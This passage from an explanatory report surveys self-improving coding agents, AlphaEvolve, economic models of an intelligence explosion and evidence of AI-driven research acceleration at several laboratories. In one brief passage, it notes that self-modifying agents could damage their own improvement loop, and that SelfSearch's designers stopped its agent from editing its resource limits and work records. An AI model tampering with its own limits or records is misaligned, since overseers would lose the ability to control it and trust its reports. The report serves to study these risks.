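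### Good coders and good ancestors

The Darwin machine relies on the assumption that agents with higher scores on coding tests are also better at improving their own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this was only weakly true. They measured the correlation between an agent's score and the best score among its descendants, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For the Darwin machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

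The Huxley–Gödel Machine therefore scores an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It divides the number of tests the clade has passed by the number it has attempted. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests, but its descendants pass 40 of 120. Its clade's score is 70 out of 180, or 39%. Agent B passes 24 of 60, but its descendants pass 66 of 120, so its clade scores 50%. The Darwin machine would tend to choose A as a parent, while the Huxley machine would tend to choose B.

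The clade score predicted the success of future descendants much better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. Wang and colleagues excluded the most closely related test results from these calculations because a clade's past success would otherwise help predict itself.

They compared the method with the Darwin machine and with SICA, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as the first coding agent to edit its entire codebase. All three started from the same agent and had at most 800 test attempts.

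| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish |
| Darwin | 53.3% | 1,231 |
| Huxley–Gödel | 56.7% | 517 |

The Huxley machine beat the Darwin machine by two tasks out of 60, too few to show clearly that it finds better agents. The saving in time is more impressive, but part of it came from keeping more processors busy at once. All three methods let later agents make the changes, so the comparison can't show what a fixed improver would have achieved.

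In a longer run, Wang and colleagues used 500 SWE-bench tasks and 8,000 test attempts. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. This was half the gain of the shorter run, with ten times as many attempts, which could mean that progress was slowing. But the longer run began with a higher score, and the shorter run's gain is less reliable because it was measured on just 60 tasks.

Most of the longer run's gain carried over to tasks that the search had not used. The final agent solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for a leading agent designed by people. All three used GPT-5 mini.

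### Changing the way changes are made

The Darwin machine could edit most of its agent, but not the step that turned test results into instructions for the next change. People had written that step specifically for coding. This worked because changing an agent is itself a coding task. An agent that gets better at another task, such as reviewing papers, does not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

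The strongest 2026 successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues), removes this restriction by putting the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes into one program, which can edit both. On coding, it did about as well as the Darwin machine. The researchers also tested it on predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, and on writing a formula that rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for moving in a particular way. The figures are medians of five runs.

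| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Original improver makes every change | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Darwin machine, adapted by people | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagent | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The hyperagent clearly beat the fixed improver on both tasks. Its lead over the adapted Darwin machine could be chance, but the hyperagent didn't need a person to adapt it. The gain on paper decisions looks larger than it was because the starting agent scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. Tossing a coin would have scored about 0.5.

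A further experiment tested the improver separately from the task. The researchers took hyperagents that had trained on papers and robots and gave them the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. This time they kept the improver fixed, so over 50 rounds it could improve only the graders.

| What the researchers carried over | Gain in grading score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
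| Only the part that does the task | 0.10 |
| Only the improver | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that a program became better at improving programs, and that the skill carried over to a new subject. The improvers had, for example, started to record which changes worked and write notes on what to try next. The size of the gain is less certain, because the untrained grader again gave answers in the wrong format, and part of the improvers' advantage came from fixing that.

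The advantage did not keep growing. When the researchers let the improvers modify themselves again and ran them for 200 rounds, those with earlier training reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trained improvers had already reached 0.63 in 50 rounds without modifying themselves, so self-modification and four times as many rounds added only about 0.01.

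Zhang and colleagues note that gains become harder to make at higher scores. Still, 0.64 was not the maximum, since a trained improver raised a grader designed by people from 0.67 to 0.70. They concluded that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, the language model, the tasks, the tests and the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

Other systems change different parts of the loop. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lets an agent compare its attempts at several tasks, or study how an agent from another line of descent handled the same task, instead of learning from one failure at a time. In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent edits itself using records of its earlier attempts at self-improvement, without any score. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which improves the strategy for choosing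 what to explore and leaves the coding agent unchanged.

When agents can change more of the process, they can also damage it more easily. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that as these methods become more open-ended, it gets harder to ensure that they keep improving instead of degenerating. The designers of SelfSearch kept the agent from changing its resource limits and the records of its work, much as Lenat had to protect part of Eurisko.

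### Speeding up the model's own training

In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, which uses two of Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests the results and bases later proposals on the best ones. Unlike the Darwin machine, it mostly works on programs other than its own. Some of those programs help to train Gemini, so AlphaEvolve comes closer to affecting the language model itself.

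The white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, reports several results from inside Google:

- **Training:** One of the programs that multiply matrices during Gemini's training ran 23% faster on average, which shortened training by 1%.
- **Data centres:** A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power.
- **Running models:** A central calculation in a Transformer became 32% faster.
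- **Chip design:** AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in a future Google chip, although other design software also found this improvement.

The matrix program accounted for only about a twentieth of training time, so speeding it up by 23% shortened training by just 1%. Even if the program had taken no time, training would have been only about 5% shorter. If AlphaEvolve could cut training time by another 1% each time Google trained a model, it would take 69 rounds to halve it.

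The saving in engineers' time was larger. Work on such programs had taken several months and now took days.

The gains held up beyond the examples used in the search. AlphaEvolve's designers set aside half of the matrix sizes for testing. Before using the data-centre rule across the company, they checked it on recent jobs that were not used in the search. According to Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius, AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google Cloud customers in 2026, so other companies can now use it on their own training programs.

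It is harder to tell whether these improvements made later ones easier. A 1% shorter training run produces a similar model slightly sooner. The fixed-improver test would compare AlphaEvolve running on a model it had helped to train with AlphaEvolve running on an older one, but Google's white paper includes no such comparison. It does include a much smaller test. AlphaEvolve can rewrite some of its instructions to Gemini, and it found worse methods of multiplying matrices when its designers turned this off.

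Some systems do change the model's weights. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve with TTT-Discover, which adapts a model's weights to a single problem. Weights adapted to one problem may be of little use for others, including designing a better model.

The Darwin machine's designers thought that an agent could eventually rewrite the program that trains its model, but left this out because training is expensive. Training would also slow the loop down. Their SWE-bench run completed 80 rounds in two weeks, two at a time, so each round took about eight hours. If every round had included a month of training, the same experiment would have taken more than three years.

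## Do returns to AI research sustain the loop?

Most self-improving coding agents leave their language model unchanged, so they can't show whether a better model speeds up development of the next one. Economists have studied this question by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote for the research institute Forethought, introduces the idea with a toy example. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of its software. The same computers can then run two AI researchers instead of one.

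The pace of progress then depends on how many papers each further doubling requires. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing. If each requires only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and unlimited doublings would fit into eight months. If the number of papers exactly doubles each time, the pace stays constant.

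### The standard equation

Most models of this loop adapt the 1995 growth model by Charles Jones, in which new ideas become harder to find. If S is software efficiency, meaning how much work a fixed set of computers can do, then

(dS/dt) / S = c · L^λ · S^(−β).

The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate of S, L is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 52% faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, then after efficiency doubles, the same effort produces 29% slower growth.

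With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model always slows down. But if AI does all the research, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. L is then proportional to S, and the equation becomes

(dS/dt) / S = c′ · S^(λ−β),

where c′ is another constant. The growth rate now rises with S if λ is greater than β. Economists usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research:

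r = λ / β.

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, so an unlimited number of doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11% longer than the one before.

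The next table gives the total gain in efficiency if the first doubling takes a month.

| Month | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 6 | 29× | 64× | 170× |
| 12 | 270× | 4,096× | 12 million× |
| 14 | 490× | 16,384× | 1 trillion× |
| 15 | 650× | 32,768× | infinite |

Even the slowing process improves software 270-fold in its first year, so progress can be fast even when r is below 1. r also doesn't measure how sharply progress accelerates. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, and an unlimited number of doublings would take 29 times as long as the first.

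### Where the acceleration stops

There must be some limit to how much efficiency gains can increase what a given set of computers can do. A pocket calculator, for example, will never match a human expert, however good its software. At that limit r is zero, since further research would not help.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a follow-up that Davidson wrote with Tom Houlden, includes such a limit in the model. Each doubling of efficiency lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the limit. Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1, well before improvement ends. If r starts at 1.2, this happens after one-sixth of the possible doublings, and the remaining five-sixths come more and more slowly. If r starts at 3.6, nearly three-quarters of the doublings happen while progress is still accelerating.

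Davidson and Houlden guessed that software would be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from its limit when AI first automated AI research. They assumed that training such an AI would take about ten thousand times as many calculations as a human brain performs by adulthood, and they allowed for a hundredfold error in either direction. They then added several guesses about how far human learning is from perfect. For example, people spend only part of their lives studying subjects relevant to AI research, and a better teacher could present the material more clearly. They called this limit a massive remaining uncertainty.

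Growth is steady only if r is exactly 1, which is the keyhole problem again. Eth and Davidson suggested that people might keep r at 1, either by deliberate policy or by alternately tightening and loosening restrictions on AI research, much as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. If effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. For example, if cumulative research doubles every 12 months and efficiency every 10 months, r is 12/10, or 1.2.

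Eth and Davidson collected estimates from Epoch AI for several kinds of software.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (allocating limited resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, per unit of data | 1.6 |
| Satisfying lists of logical conditions | 3.5 |

They gave most weight to image recognition, where Epoch had the best data, though even there the plausible range was 0.8 to 2.4. They raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 because measurements of efficiency miss many gains in what AI can do. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, whereas it stays fixed in this scenario.

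Davidson and Houlden made similar adjustments one at a time.

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start with the efficiency of training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Double it, because more efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and tools | 4 |
| Allow for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments | 3 |
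| Remove gains that came from working at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for software being closer to its limit by 2030 | 1.2 |

The factor of two in the second step is a compromise. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. With 1.7, the final result would be almost exactly 1, so a modest disagreement about this adjustment is enough to remove the acceleration.

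They assumed that r lay between 0.4 and 3.6 and was distributed log-uniformly, so that it was as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. They put the chance that progress would accelerate at first at about 60%. That figure follows from their assumption, since 58% of the distribution lies above 1, so it summarises their judgement about r and is not separate evidence for it.

Davidson and Houlden also estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. These results depend heavily on the initial jump in speed when AI takes over. They imagined replacing every human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. Because researchers duplicate work and need experiments, their simple model estimated that this 900-fold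 increase in thinking would make progress only about 15 times as fast. They settled on a more cautious median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32. A large jump could produce several years of progress in one year even if each doubling then took longer than the last.

### Epoch's doubts

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published new estimates of the returns to AI research for Epoch AI. Their central estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models were between 1.2 and 1.9, but they argued that such estimates could not settle whether the returns are high enough to sustain the loop.

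Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out what those figures would imply. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at AI companies. If AI did all the research, r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. They acknowledged that the estimate of r relies on limited data and a highly simplified model.

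Ho and Whitfill's first doubt is about how to measure research effort. They counted published papers on language processing, but some of the ideas in language models came from other fields. For example, the Transformer's residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, drew heavily on image-recognition research.

They also estimated r from OpenAI's staff and computing power instead of paper counts. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, r is about 0.96, roughly half the 1.9 they got for language models by counting papers. This method leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic effort probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

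Progress in software is just as hard to measure. Only average rates of improvement were available, so the estimates rest on the assumption that progress was steady, even though reasoning models may have accelerated it.

The equation may also fail when research effort grows very quickly. Jones designed it for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and it places no limit on how much researchers can achieve in a given time. With enough AI researchers, it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some experiments take longer than that. It also counts researchers, which leaves open how many ordinary ones it takes to match a brilliant one.

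Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments to replace some of these assumptions with measurements:

- Train models with different combinations of old and new data and algorithms, to find out how much software progress comes from data.
- Give research teams different computing budgets at random, then compare how much each team improves its software.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

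Patel and Han's comparison of old and new training data, described earlier, is an experiment of the first kind, though it used small models. Most researchers cannot run the third kind, because testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

The simple equation assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A restaurant that hires ten times as many cooks may serve more dishes by planning better, but if every dish needs an hour in the restaurant's only oven, the extra cooks will mostly wait.

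Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If thinking becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, σ is the percentage by which firms increase their use of computing power relative to thinking. A common formula for research effort, F, is

F = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is computing power for experiments, L is thinking, and a is the weight on computing power. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to K^a · L^(1−a). In the next table, K is fixed, the two inputs have equal weight, and only L increases.

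| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times as much thinking | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× effort | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 270× | 250,000× |

If σ is above 1, abundant thinking can eventually make up for scarce experiments, and the condition for acceleration is still r above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must be multiplied by the weight on thinking. Ho and Whitfill put that weight at about a third, which would bring all their estimates below 1. Their figure of 1.9 for language models would become about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden used a weight of a half, and their median of 1.2 already includes it.

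If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that more thinking cannot raise. Acceleration could then continue only if ideas became easier to find, in which case human researchers alone would be enough to sustain it. But the ceiling can be high. In the table's example, it is twice the original effort when σ is 0.5 and 512 times when σ is 0.9. A compute bottleneck could therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow a large temporary one.

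Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the laboratories had needed computing power and researchers in fixed proportions, they would have spent a growing share of their budgets on researchers. They didn't, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

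They then counted how many experiments the size of a leading model's training run each laboratory could afford, instead of counting computing power. These experiments had become more expensive because leading models had grown so much, yet laboratories spent an increasing share of their budgets on computing. This gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but zero is within the margin of error and would mean that thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

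The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs large experiments. Whitfill and Wu preferred the second version, but the data are weak because they had no figures for research computing at most of these companies. Instead, they applied OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training computing to every company and year.

More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for any given experiment. But if a laboratory uses the gain to train a more powerful model on the same computers, it can still run only the same number of full-sized experiments. Eth and Davidson pointed out that small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But small experiments can miss ideas that, like the Transformer, help most at large scale.

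Davidson and Houlden report that researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, thought they would progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. This suggests that people would find ways around a shortage, but the researchers were guessing about a situation they had not experienced. Their estimate for a tenfold cut in computing power is also weak evidence of what would happen if the amount of thinking increased a thousandfold.

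Training data could be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that from 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI can generate its own practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In biology, AI may have to wait for results from the physical world, which are slower and more expensive to obtain.

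### Before AI does all the research

The estimates so far concern what would happen after full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues gave a condition that also applies while people still do part of the work. They traced a small gain around the loop: better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research leads to better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself without extra people or computing power if

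(returns to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. This version requires measuring how strongly each step affects the next, but not a complete theory of how people, AI systems and experiments combine.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Based on past data, raising the score by one point requires training to become about 15% more efficient. They also assumed that efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year, which implies that the returns to research equal 1. The loop therefore sustains itself if a one-point rise makes research about 15% more productive, because that is enough to produce the next point.

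Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each additional point in a model's score had actually raised productivity by roughly 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than the model Anthropic had released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues thought that the staff had probably overestimated the gain, but that the effect of each point was growing.

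This result also depends on r, the returns to research. If r were 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from papers on language models, the threshold would be about 8% instead of 15%, and the same 9% would exceed it. The calculation is therefore fairly weak evidence that the loop was below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues also described ways an acceleration could be limited. AI might greatly improve the parts of model training that are easy to test, but the acceleration might then stop because other parts hadn't improved. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. They called such temporary accelerations growth spurts. AI might also rapidly become better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at most other work, in which case software progress would accelerate with little effect on the wider economy.

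Revenue could also strengthen the overall loop. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for chips and data that make later AI more capable. The whole system can then accelerate even if the software loop alone is too weak to sustain acceleration. This feedback would be slower than a change to software, however, because chips take time to buy and install.

### More researchers or better ones

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions measuring research effort with a single number. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

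His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, and progress is limited by the tasks that people still have to do. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks without increasing the total amount of AI work.

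Tadepalli estimated capability using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of tasks that AI can complete. On his estimate of how research time is spread across short and long tasks, each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If people had 100 hours of work left, one doubling would leave 40 hours and the next 16.

He expressed both conditions as returns that must exceed 1, like r. He then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for the inputs.

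| Returns to research | Central estimate | 95% range | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions together | – | – | 49% |

Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. This was surprising because discussions of automation tend to concentrate on which tasks AI still can't do. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress mattered more than everything else combined. The share of draws with an explosion rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

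Tadepalli warned that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. His model counts the computing power that AI researchers need to think, but not what they need to run experiments or train new models. If computing power for either ran short, fewer draws would end in an explosion.

### What an estimate above 1 can show

Ord points out that models of this kind mostly describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. They may understate what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. Modelling that would require a suitable scale for intelligence. Even the length of tasks that AI can complete is an imperfect scale, because it could become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, without the system becoming infinitely intelligent.

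As the emulated engineers showed, growth can reach infinity only if cycles shrink towards zero fast enough. Ord adds that the gains from each cycle don't have to increase. A system that gained 1 unit, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on could still reach infinity if its cycles shortened fast enough.

The most obvious obstacle to short cycles is training, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. Eth and Davidson argued that AI could use part of each efficiency gain to speed up training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could finish a run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more powerful. They expected retraining to delay an explosion more than prevent it. Ord considers it highly unlikely that cycles could become arbitrarily short.

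Ord argues that no measurement of r over a limited period can prove whether growth will become infinite, because r might start above 1 and fall as easy improvements run out, or start below 1 and rise as AI takes over more of the work. He still counts such measurements as evidence, but he would also look at how r is changing and how far the cycle can shorten. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report how long their cycles take, especially for the main training run and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

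## Are AI laboratories already speeding themselves up?

AI agents now do a large and growing amount of work inside the leading laboratories. They might raise the pace of research once, as a tractor does for a farm, or they might start a self-sustaining loop in which each new model helps more than the last and the pace keeps rising.

A single boost wears off, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Suppose that, in the standard growth equation, software efficiency normally triples every year, β (how much harder ideas become to find) is 0.5, and a new assistant suddenly doubles the pace of software progress. If the assistant never improves, while staff and computing power grow as before, the pace drifts back towards the old one. The last row of the table assumes that the pace rises by 40% a year.

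| Pace compared with the old trend | At first | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant never improves | 2.0× | 1.4× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| AI help grows just enough to offset harder ideas | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| AI help grows faster than that | 2.0× | 2.8× | 3.9× | 5.5× |

Only the last row describes an accelerating loop, but the middle row also requires AI that keeps getting more helpful. One unusually strong model could instead make test scores jump once and then rise at the old pace. These patterns are hard to tell apart with a year or so of noisy data.

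### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

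METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

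Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to such tests than its rivals do.

The unreleased models make it hard to argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to their old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue this. Newer data also raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. However, the jump may still account for part of the increase. When LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, the points fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

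METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

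### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

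Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

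In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones, so the announcement is closer to a forecast than to a second measurement.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

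Cotra worked backwards from the doubling. Capability depends on both software and training compute, so if only software sped up, it had to improve more than twice as fast. She used a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and the experiments needed to test ideas. If the two matter equally, the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to software, or four to nine times. Easy ideas had also been running out faster for several months, so she settled on a roughly tenfold boost to labour.

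A tenfold boost in this sense means every researcher does ten days of work in one day. Hiring nine more people per researcher would achieve much less, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work and wait for each other.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a boost of about twelvefold from internal models. This fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well, but staff are poor judges of such boosts. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly questions a claim of fourfold productivity, asking what the question was and how long people had spent on it.

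Another of Anthropic's figures is harder to reconcile with a tenfold boost. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task meant completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. If that share of the work took no time and AI gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a tenfold boost would therefore have to come from tasks that people still lead. The 26% is uncertain because Claude supplied some of the ratings behind it.

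### Computing power, staff or a late start

METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle whether extra computing power for experiments helped. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the argument is that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power too. Tadepalli uses a formula of Ryan Greenblatt's in which

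software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

For a laboratory's software to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour has to become 5.3 times as productive if research compute stays on its old path. If research compute rises in step with labour, a 2.5-fold increase in each is enough. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for extra research compute brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%.

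AI may still deserve some of the credit, since better agents make extra chips worth buying. But an acceleration that needs more chips at every step is limited by how fast the company can obtain them. A software-only loop could run much faster.

Hiring is a less likely explanation. Cotra assumes that Anthropic's workforce kept growing at roughly its old rate, in which case hiring would help explain the earlier trend but not the change in it. She also doubts that any amount of hiring could have produced the same speed-up.

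The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a more troublesome alternative in a comment on METR's report, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread. Nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. The two doublings did not combine to make the leading models improve four times as fast, so Anthropic's could be the gain from training models to reason, arriving a year or so late.

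Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability around the release of the first reasoning models. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

This explanation fits the public data, which look more like one change of slope than a steadily steepening curve. METR agrees that other factors helped start the acceleration, but it attributes most of the continued high pace to AI. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this view, so outsiders can't tell from the evidence which explanation is right.

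### Steady growth elsewhere

METR also measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November, METR estimated that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On its newer, harder tasks, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

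This is about twice as fast as METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months. But *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an update early in 2026, had already put growth at about tenfold a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months. Time horizons therefore seem to have grown very fast but at a steady rate throughout 2026, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of computing budgets, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November.

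Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

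In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI's help has only offset the growing difficulty of research, because the index would then stay on its earlier trend. The October report is the better evidence because it rests on measurements.

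### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers work than about how fast its models improve. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) estimates that agents work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

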